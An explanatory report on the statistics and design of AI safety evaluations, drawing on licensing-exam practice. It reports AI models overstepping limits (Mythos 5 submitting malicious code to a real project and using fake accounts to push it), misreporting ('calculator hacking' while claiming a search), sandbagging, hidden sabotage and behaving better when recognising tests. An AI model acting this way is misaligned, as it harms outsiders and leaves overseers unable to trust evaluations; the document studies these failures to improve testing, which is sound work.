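In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method from Anthropic for using a small set of test requests to forecast the risk from a much larger one. They measure the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour, even if the request usually fails to do so. They then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow as more requests are added. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

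A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful if it is far below the acceptable rate, but much less useful if it is close. Forecasts of how dangerous the single worst request would be were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts also depend on real requests coming from the same source as the test requests and on attackers not adapting their approach, which a determined attacker would do.

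### Requests that resemble one another

So far, 520 requests have counted as 520 independent trials. But people who write tests often produce many requests from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Miller describes the two extremes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). A group of related questions counts as one question if the model's results within it always agree, and every question counts in full if the results are unrelated.

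Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases in between. With m requests in an average group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 requests count as about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends that developers use a method that models the groups directly for any bound they publish.

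Real test sets can contain fewer independent requests than their size suggests. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the requests in four sets of attacks by similarity of meaning and concluded that ordinary methods overstate the number of independent requests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They tested only two small models, but they also found clusters of similar requests in HarmBench. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case from outside safety testing. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models tend to get all the questions about a rule right or all of them wrong, so its more than 5,000 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

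Developers can also leave it unclear what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of these were harmful. The published numbers support a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, but they can't be used to calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harms and trials.

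### Requests that don't resemble real use

A larger sample of test requests doesn't help if they are unlike the requests a model gets in use. Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users. On a scale of similarity in wording, the test requests scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real ones. Unless there is some reason to think that a model behaves alike on both, a clean result on the test requests puts no limit on its failures in use. The comparison covers only ordinary users, though, and the test requests may well resemble those of real attackers. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

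Difficult requests do not always make a test stricter, though many developers assume they do, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave. Four successive models in the GPT-5 series had clean results on the extremism prompts. Yet all four produced extremist content in real use, and the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

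Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose a more representative test. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. When the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts on the same categories.

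The simulation was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated software and the real system, which they may be able to fix.

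### What a skilled attack is worth

These calculations assume a fixed list of requests, but a skilled tester changes tactics in response to the model. Kaur's formula also covers this case if we replace the two harm rates with the chances that a campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, as in the earlier example, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. At a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 harmless answers for the same reduction. Two failed campaigns divide the odds by 81, and three by 729.

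These numbers are illustrative, and they depend on the gap between the two chances. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than a single failure of the more discriminating campaign would cut them.

The campaigns must also be independent. An expert who tries a hundred approaches, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again, with a different expert or at least without notes from the first.

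Testers can measure how often a campaign detects unsafe models by running it on positive controls, which are models known to have the problem. They also need models without the problem, to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did both at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign ones. An auditor who didn't know which models were which studied the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations per model and correctly classified all five within two hours.

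The result is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample. By the exact counterpart of the rule of three for successes, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the odds of sabotage by a factor of only 1.6, even if the audit never raised a false flag. To show that an audit catches at least 90% of such models, testers would need to catch 29 out of 29.

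In the same experiment, the automated system exposed only one of the three saboteurs when it worked without the human auditor. It usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but those cases did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. A positive control therefore has to test the same procedure that the developer will use on the real model, including any human review.

Detection was less reliable in a larger set of controls. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Even if the investigator never produced a false positive, a clean result at the 58% detection rate would cut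 the odds that a model has a hidden behaviour by a factor of only 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure false positives, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator always had to make ten guesses.

Success also depended strongly on how the models were trained. With the best tool, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but it did much worse with models that had learned them from examples. A developer doesn't know which kind of control a real problem would resemble, so a high detection rate on one kind may not apply to it. The measured rate will also be too high if the real model, unlike the controls, behaves differently when tested.

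Much red teaming is done without such numbers and doesn't need them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often use red teaming as an existence proof, to find examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of. If they find none, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same testers find such behaviour in models that have it.

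### When a clean result can certify a model

Kaur's analysis is the strongest case for reading some evaluations as certificates. If a harm is common enough to show up in a test of practical size, and the test requests resemble real ones, a clean result can certify that the rate is below a stated bound. Suppose a company allows its customer service chatbot to insult at most 1 customer in 100. If the chatbot answers 520 independent, representative messages without an insult and the grading is reliable, the company has good grounds to say the chatbot meets that standard, even if no test can prove it safe.

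In work from OpenAI, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 samples of real use of GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment. They found none and put an upper bound of about 0.003% on the rate of each kind. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, but they more cautiously assumed only that the audit would notice a behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour at the stated rate would occur about 20 times on average in a sample that size, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

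The claim is usefully precise enough to be proved wrong, but it has three weaknesses. The evidence that the audit would notice ten cases is limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the method would have caught in an earlier model. The sample left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. The conversations also took place after the model's release, so the bound couldn't have informed the decision to release it.

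Before a release, a developer would have to rely on simulated answers and leave room for error. The forecast rate of calculator hacking, 1.7 per 100,000 answers, was too low by a factor of 21. A developer that could accept 1 in 1,000 would still have made the right decision using that forecast, but one with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have approved a model that hacked at more than three times the limit.

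### What a rate leaves out

A model has a dangerous capability if anyone can get a harmful answer from it at all, however rarely it gives one in response to a certain mix of requests. Kaur treats capability as a separate question from the rate of harmful answers, and one on which a clean result has almost no bearing, because the test would probably miss a rare harmful answer even if the model could give it. If testers do get a dangerous answer and can reproduce it, and their procedure produces such a finding by mistake only 1% of the time, the odds that the model has the capability can rise a hundredfold.

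Attackers can sometimes get harmful instructions that a model rarely gives by repeating the request. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing working instructions, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them at least once, and someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance. A developer might notice and block the account, but nobody can block someone who runs a downloaded model. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among thousands of refusals and wrong answers, so repetition helps an expert more than a beginner.

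To estimate how much harm a model does in the world, a developer has to multiply its rate of harmful answers per request by the number of requests, the chance that a harmful answer leads to damage, and the size of that damage. At a million requests a day, a model with a harm rate of one in a million gives about one harmful answer a day, as Angell and colleagues note. That is remarkably good behavior if the answer is an insult, but a serious problem for the developer if it is a workable plan for a pathogen, even though the model would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 99.9% of the time.

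The chance that an answer leads to damage can also be very low. Few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks, even with AI. Nobody could have learned this by counting harmful answers, because completing the tasks depended on what people could do with the answers.

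## How a model can pass without being safe

Calculations based on clean test results hold only if an unsafe model behaves as badly in the test as it does elsewhere. The model may look safer than it is if the testers don't bring out what it can do, if the developer has trained or chosen it to pass that test, or if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Claude Mythos 5 shows that a model can pass safety evaluations without being safe. Anthropic released the model in June 2026. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst run, Mythos 5 left the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and used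 fake accounts to press for its approval. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had also attacked real systems during one of Anthropic's own tests. In a September 2026 assessment of that incident and three others, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder forms.

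In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Each exercise began with a record of failed attempts, after which the model could keep to its permitted target or attack an outsider. The AISI researchers also read the written reasoning to see why the models stopped short of an attack.

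| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
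| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

### Weak elicitation

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had clean results, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it met an obstacle. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, did try to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the increase. If so, GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs are weak evidence that it would refrain from an easy attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

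Tests of ability have the same problem. UK AISI measured how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It varied the budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) up to 100 million per run. The models kept completing more steps as the budget grew, so a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a lower ability for the same model.

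In a long task, small improvements in the success rate of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a 32-step attack fails as soon as any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack in only about 3% of runs. At 95% per step it would complete 19%, and at 98% it would complete 52%. A tester who records only whether the whole attack worked could therefore see almost no successes from a model that would succeed about half the time with slightly better tools.

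More attempts can raise a measured result just as sharply. This happened when Angell and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B's replies thousands of times instead of taking only the most likely one.

Licensing examiners face a similar problem when a candidate sits an exam in a noisy room or without the extra time a disability requires. Margolis and colleagues discuss adjustments for such candidates as a matter of fairness. A candidate who fails because of poor conditions has good reason to complain, but a developer whose model scores low for the same reason may be pleased, and the people at risk don't know the test went badly.

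The best reply is the exception Barnett and Thiergart make for misuse, where testers need only outdo the likely attackers. If testers spend far more than an attacker could, and further spending stops improving the result, their failure is substantial evidence that attackers would fail too. But the results for the models AISI tested were still improving with more spending at the budgets it tried. The comparison also goes out of date, because attackers can use next year's tools on a model tested with this year's.

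Extra testing also has to cover the right situations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. Yet when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare across the transcripts because the situation was rare. Before release, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Running its existing tests a thousand times more would probably not have exposed the problem.

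### Retakes and chosen versions

Suppose a candidate is below the required standard but has a 20% chance of passing any one attempt by luck. If the attempts are independent, the candidate has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Margolis and colleagues treat retakes as a special problem for the accuracy of pass and fail decisions.

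Retakes also make a pass weaker evidence of competence. If a competent candidate passes 90% of the time and the weak one 20%, the competent candidate is 4.5 times as likely to pass on a single attempt. Within five attempts, the competent candidate is almost certain to pass, but is only about 1.5 times as likely to do so as the weak one. An employer who knows that someone passed, but not how often they tried, can conclude much less than a pass seems to show.

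Examiners allow retakes because people learn. Someone who fails in February may study contract law and deserve to pass in July. The calculation applies only to candidates whose ability stays the same.

AI developers often test several versions of a model during training. A developer might run the same alignment evaluations on each version, use the failures to guide further training, and release the first version that passes. If the developer was going to continue until a version passed, the pass alone is no evidence of safety, because it would have come whether or not the training solved the problem. The released version may behave well in general, but it may also have learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or have passed by luck.

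A model is most likely to pass by luck when it rarely gives harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench's 520 requests. If a developer tests three equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 93%. If the versions instead give harmful answers to 1 in 100 requests, the chance that at least one of five passes is less than 3%. The figures for several versions assume that their results are independent, which overstates the effect of luck when the versions fail on the same requests.

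If a developer keeps training a model until the best testers find nothing, it is selecting for a model that passes their tests. This is true even if the testers change their methods as the model improves, although such tests are harder to pass and so give better evidence than a fixed list of questions.

Testing many versions can also help, because a training process that eventually produces a model able to hide its faults may first produce clumsier versions that reveal them. Suppose five versions share the same fault and each independent test has an 80% chance of finding it. The chance that all five tests miss it is only 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. Repeated testing is therefore valuable if the developer treats any failure as evidence about later versions, but harmful if the developer disregards earlier failures once a version passes.

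Economists call the underlying problem Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) apply it to both benchmarks and the training meant to make models behave in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They caution that a mismatch between a model's score and its real behaviour doesn't reveal the cause. The model may have seen the test questions, or the questions may have been a poor sample.

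Exposure to test questions can make a model look more dangerous on one evaluation and safer on another. If answers to a virology test leak into the training data, the model may score too high and be wrongly flagged as dangerous. A model that has learned the expected replies to a set of harmful requests can pass a test that uses them and still help someone who asks for something new. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that scores can overstate how well a model does on new material unless test makers protect, update or redesign their tests.

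Exam coaching has the same two sides. A course that teaches contract law, which bar candidates are supposed to study, makes a pass more deserved, but one that teaches leaked answers raises the score without making the candidate a better lawyer. Margolis and colleagues therefore count breaches of exam security among the threats to validity.

Training on a test's subject is legitimate when the improvement extends to what the test was meant to represent. To check this, a developer needs tests that it used neither in training nor in choosing among versions. Anthropic studied "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. After Anthropic added more alignment exercises to training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This is the result real learning should produce, although Anthropic both trained the model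 and designed the test.

Anthropic has since added exercises modelled on the incidents to its pre-release tests. Passing them will be useful evidence about a future model only if the company hasn't trained that model until it passed those particular exercises.

### Recognising the test

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters when the test measures habits, as alignment evaluations do, or when the model might want to score badly, as it might on a dangerous-capability evaluation. A driver who speeds every day can keep to the limit with an examiner in the car, so the examiner learns that the candidate can drive safely, but not how the candidate drives alone. Recognizing the test does no harm on a bar exam, because it doesn't tell a candidate what contract law says.

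Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises, but they also recognised the tests much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as a purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer models' restraint to better alignment.

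XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the two assessments, says both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and newer models far better. According to the report, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the difference, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

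Both explanations can be partly right, but the published rates limit how much recognition alone could explain. Suppose training changed nothing, and Mythos 5.1 would attack in 60% of the runs where it didn't recognise the test, which was Mythos 5's overall rate, and in none of the runs where it did. To attack in only 0.3% of all runs, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of them. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but it would be hard to do.

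If Mythos 5.1 instead recognised 90% of the tests, its rate in the remaining runs would be 3%, ten times the measured rate but still a large improvement on 60%. The estimate is rough because 0.3% is only one run out of 300. By the usual 5% convention, the true overall rate could be as high as about 1.6%, which would put the rate without recognition at about 16%. A buyer who will use the model on real work needs to know the rate without recognition, which can't be determined from the headline figure alone.

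#### Two kinds of suspicion

A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct tends to be more careful, but one that suspects its surroundings are fake can be less careful, because an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of them.

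Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated the earlier Mythos 5 incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5 took them in 80%. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The two tests didn't count exactly the same actions, but the wide gap between their results suggests the choice of scenario mattered at least as much as the choice of model. A developer who ran only AISI's exercises would have been far more reassured than one who ran only Anthropic's.

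An attack should be taken seriously even if the model called its target imaginary. During the July incident, Mythos 5 called a real person imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 invalid arguments that models gave for concluding that a target wasn't real. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer wasn't human, although many human developers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

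Models also sometimes mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of cases in the company's internal use. They therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has said the situation isn't real.

#### Asking the model

Testers can't determine whether a model is safe by asking it what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding as many as 16 facts indicating that the developer was a real outsider. With about four of these facts added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked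 in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, so the wording matters. But most of these models would have passed an evaluation made up of questions, a result their actions contradicted. Critics of the psychologists' licensing exam similarly worried about candidates who can choose the right response from a list but can't carry it out with a client.

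#### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation might deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected under pressure from testers, but this doesn't show that models do it in ordinary evaluations. UK AISI studied a related behaviour by giving models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging their work. When Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why, and lists test recognition as an important limitation of its results.

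The main way to check whether a model is holding back is to train it directly on the task. If it still fails after training on many correct examples, it is more likely to be unable than unwilling. This works best where testers have enough good examples and can measure success clearly. It does little for an alignment evaluation, because training a model to behave well on the test removes the evidence of how it behaves without that training.

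#### What would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would vary how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the temptation and the instructions the same. A model that behaves well only because it recognises tests should misbehave more as the scenario becomes more convincing, while a model that training has improved should behave about the same throughout. Comparing runs in which the model does and doesn't state a suspicion that it is being tested is less reliable, because the right choice may also be easiest in obviously artificial scenarios.

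Researchers could also alter the model's internal signals of recognising a test to see how its behaviour changes. So far, published measurements of these signals mostly show how common recognition is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For later models, Anthropic has used a narrower measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and another model judges whether awareness of being tested affected a specific choice.

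On that measure, evaluation awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because the audit was too favourable if awareness led the model to refuse an attack it would otherwise have made, and may have been too harsh if the model played along with a scenario it considered fake.

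Recognizing a test would matter much less if models behaved the same whether or not they thought they were being tested. Anthropic asks this of its models in the document that sets out how they should behave. They may point out a suspected test, but they should act as if the consequences may be real. Experiments would have to establish whether they do.

### The damage to certificates and floors

Weak elicitation makes an evaluation less useful both as a minimum screen and as a proof of safety. In the example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, a test that catches 30 of the dangerous models instead of 80 lets 50 more through the screen, and passing it is almost worthless as proof of safety. But if a model has actually completed a dangerous task, that result is valid even if the testers' tools were poor.

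Retakes can undo correct flags. If each dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing and gets five independent attempts, about 67 of the 100 will eventually pass. Nearly all the 900 safe models will also pass, so about 7% of the models that pass will be dangerous. The evaluation then stops only 33 dangerous models, instead of the 80 it would stop with a single attempt. The problem comes from ignoring the earlier flags, and it disappears if the developer has repaired the fault between attempts.

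Test recognition is the most serious problem for a certificate of safety because more testing of the same kind may not help. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous models recognise every test and behave well whenever they are tested. Even if endless testing catches the other 80 and never flags a safe model, about 2% of the models that pass will still be dangerous. That might be tolerable if the harm were minor, but if releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times the damage of delaying a safe one, the chance that a passing model is dangerous would have to be below about 0.1% to justify releasing it.

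A minimum screen is still useful in that case because it stops the 80 models that misbehave during testing. But the models it misses are the ones best at telling a test from real use, and they may also be among the most capable.

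## How to design an evaluation as a floor

The designer of a minimum screen has to choose what it tests, which result counts as a flag, how results in different areas combine and how long a clean result stays valid. Licensing examiners face the same choices, and some of their solutions also work for AI evaluations.

### Choosing what to test

The number of items a test has on each subject often has little to do with how much harm that subject could cause. HarmBench, for instance, has more items on copyright than on chemical and biological harm.

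Licensing bodies guard against this by asking practitioners separately how common a task is and how important it is. The American Board for Certification in Orthotics, Prosthetics & Pedorthics' *Practice Analysis of Certified Pedorthists* (2017) did this for 59 tasks in a survey of people who fit therapeutic footwear. Thirty-seven of the tasks had an average frequency of at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. An exam based on frequency alone would consist mostly of those tasks and could omit a rare one that injures patients when it goes wrong. Kane describes licensing requirements as protection against mistakes that could put clients at risk, and a mistake in a rare task can do that just as easily.

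The designer then needs a task that bears on the danger. In an article for The Bar Examiner (2002), Kane describes how police and fire departments used to set minimum heights and weights because they wanted strong recruits. US courts threw out several of these rules because nobody had shown that they related to the job. Employers turned to tests closer to the work, such as aerobic capacity, which researchers had found to matter in fighting fires. A general biology score is like the old height rule, because it may go along with a dangerous ability but isn't one itself. Planning how to acquire a virus is closer to what a weapon-maker would need.

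### Setting the passing score

Kane distinguishes a performance standard, which describes in words what is good enough, from a passing score, which expresses that standard as a number. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold works like a performance standard, since it describes significant help to people with basic training. Anthropic's cutoff of 0.80 on the virus-acquisition tasks works like a passing score.

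Licensing bodies usually turn the description into a passing score with some version of the Angoff method. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just qualified and estimates, for each question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The passing score is the sum of the panel's average estimates. In Kane's example of a four-question test, the averages are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, which sum to 2, so a candidate needs two correct answers to pass.

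The NextGen UBE, a new American bar exam, is a large-scale example of the method. Schwartz (2025), who heads psychometrics at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), describes a three-day meeting of 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials from 40 jurisdictions. They first agreed on what a minimally qualified candidate can do, then made Angoff estimates, discussed them and made them again. On the second day, they read answers from a trial exam that more than 2,000 people had taken and picked out those that only just deserved to pass. On the last day, they said which passing scores and failure rates they would find reasonable, as a check on their earlier judgements.

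Schwartz reports that the three methods agreed closely, but they didn't produce one exact passing score. NCBE (2025) recommended a score between 610 and 620, on a scale from 500 to 750, and each jurisdiction chooses its own. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists 610 for Iowa, 616 for Maryland and 620 for Illinois. Oregon set 615 for July 2026 and 620 for later exams, so a candidate who scores 617 there would pass in July but fail with the same score on the next exam. According to the ABA Journal, NCBE's advisers also considered a range that corresponded to the old exam's passing scores. However, the law professor Deborah Merritt points out that the two exams test different mixes of knowledge and skills.

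The choice is a policy judgement because it decides who suffers from mistakes. Margolis and colleagues note that an exam harms candidates when it wrongly fails them and harms society when it passes someone incompetent. A panel can estimate how competent people with a given score are, but no statistic determines how many wrongful failures are acceptable to prevent one dangerous pass. Panel members also have their own interests. Experienced practitioners may want a high passing score that limits competition, and teachers may want a low one that makes their schools look good. A panel for an AI evaluation therefore needs people who would bear the harm, and shouldn't consist mainly of people who gain from a release.

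To use the Angoff method on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a panel would imagine the weakest model whose help would matter to an attacker. Margolis and colleagues warn that people who qualified long ago may overestimate what a borderline candidate knows. This error sets the cutoff score too high. A licensing exam then fails some competent people, while a dangerous-capability evaluation lets through dangerous models that score below the cutoff.

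Kane prefers methods that start from real performances. In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort candidates into those who clearly meet the standard and those who clearly don't, then choose the score that best separates the two groups. AI testers could do something similar by giving their questions to experienced virologists and to undergraduates. Repeating this with another panel, as Margolis and colleagues recommend, would show how much the cutoff depends on the panel that set it.

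### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can set the line below the level where danger begins. Kane gives the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. The stresses of a typical local earthquake determine the minimum strength a building needs, but somebody has to judge how much extra strength to require.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* uses "critical capability levels" as its capability thresholds and sets a separate "alert threshold" for its early-warning evaluations. The company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels to the framework in some areas, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

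A margin has to allow for errors in the score. Suppose danger begins at a true score of 70, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A threshold of 70 would miss half of the models whose true score is exactly 70. Lowering it to 63.4 would cut that to 5%, but would also flag half of the models whose true score is 63.4, even though they are below the danger level.

The margin also has to cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Under the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must account for gaps and limitations in their evaluations when they quantify their safety margin, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A developer with weaker tests should therefore leave a wider margin. But no practical margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%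 on buffer overflows, so a margin can't replace good elicitation.

### Averages and separate minimums

Suppose an evaluation scores safety in five areas, with higher scores for safer behaviour. A model that scores 95 in four areas and 40 in the fifth averages 84. It would pass a rule that requires an average of at least 80, but fail one that requires at least 70 in each area. If the 40 is for refusing to help with biological weapons, the four high scores don't reduce that danger.

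Separate minimums also wrongly stop more models that are sound, and Kane argues against requiring a separate pass in each area of law for the same reason. If five independent screens each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, about 23% of sound models will fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

The rule for combining scores made a large difference to how many candidates failed a Japanese certification exam for family doctors. Onishi and three colleagues (2018) analysed the results of 251 candidates on the exam's four parts: a clinical test marked by doctors, ratings of communication by people acting as patients, multiple-choice questions and a portfolio of cases. When each part had its own minimum, 47 candidates failed (18.7%), compared with 12 (4.8%) under a weighted average. The results don't show whether the other 35 had a dangerous weakness or were unlucky on the day.

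Onishi et al. also estimated how consistent the results would be, on scales where 1 is perfect. They estimated 0.86 for the average and 0.33 for four separate minimums. These are different statistics, so the gap is only a rough guide, but each separate minimum does add another chance of failing by accident. Merging the two clinical parts raised the 0.33 to 0.50.

Designers can combine the two rules by averaging scores within an area and requiring a minimum in each. A former clinical skills exam for US medical students had three parts, and students had to pass each one. One part combined marks for examining patients and for writing up the findings, and the other two tested communication and spoken English. An AI developer could likewise average the scores on 200 questions about one stage of making a weapon, because a single question is weak evidence, while keeping the scores for biology and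 cyberattacks separate.

Another way to reduce false flags is to repeat a flagged screen with fresh items and count the flag only if the model is flagged again. If the two results are independent, five such screens would stop about 1% of sound models instead of 23%. But requiring two flags also misses more dangerous models. A screen that catches 90% of them on one attempt would catch 81% on both.

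### Mistakes that decide the result alone

Some licensing exams fail a candidate for one serious mistake, however good the rest of the work is. Testing experts have called the items where this can happen "killer items". *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors* (Buckendahl and Davis-Becker, 2012) examines the practice in a US dental exam in which candidates perform some procedures on real patients and others on artificial teeth.

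The argument for failing a candidate on a single item is that good work elsewhere doesn't make up for an act that could seriously harm a patient. But a single item is a very unreliable measure, and experts who care about their field tend to regard too many things as critical. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker suggest asking whether a practitioner could correct the mistake. A dentist can often improve a badly shaped cavity before filling it, but can't restore healthy tooth after drilling the wrong one. They use this test to question some of the dental exam's rules, such as automatically failing a candidate for an unreadable X-ray, when a dentist might simply take another.

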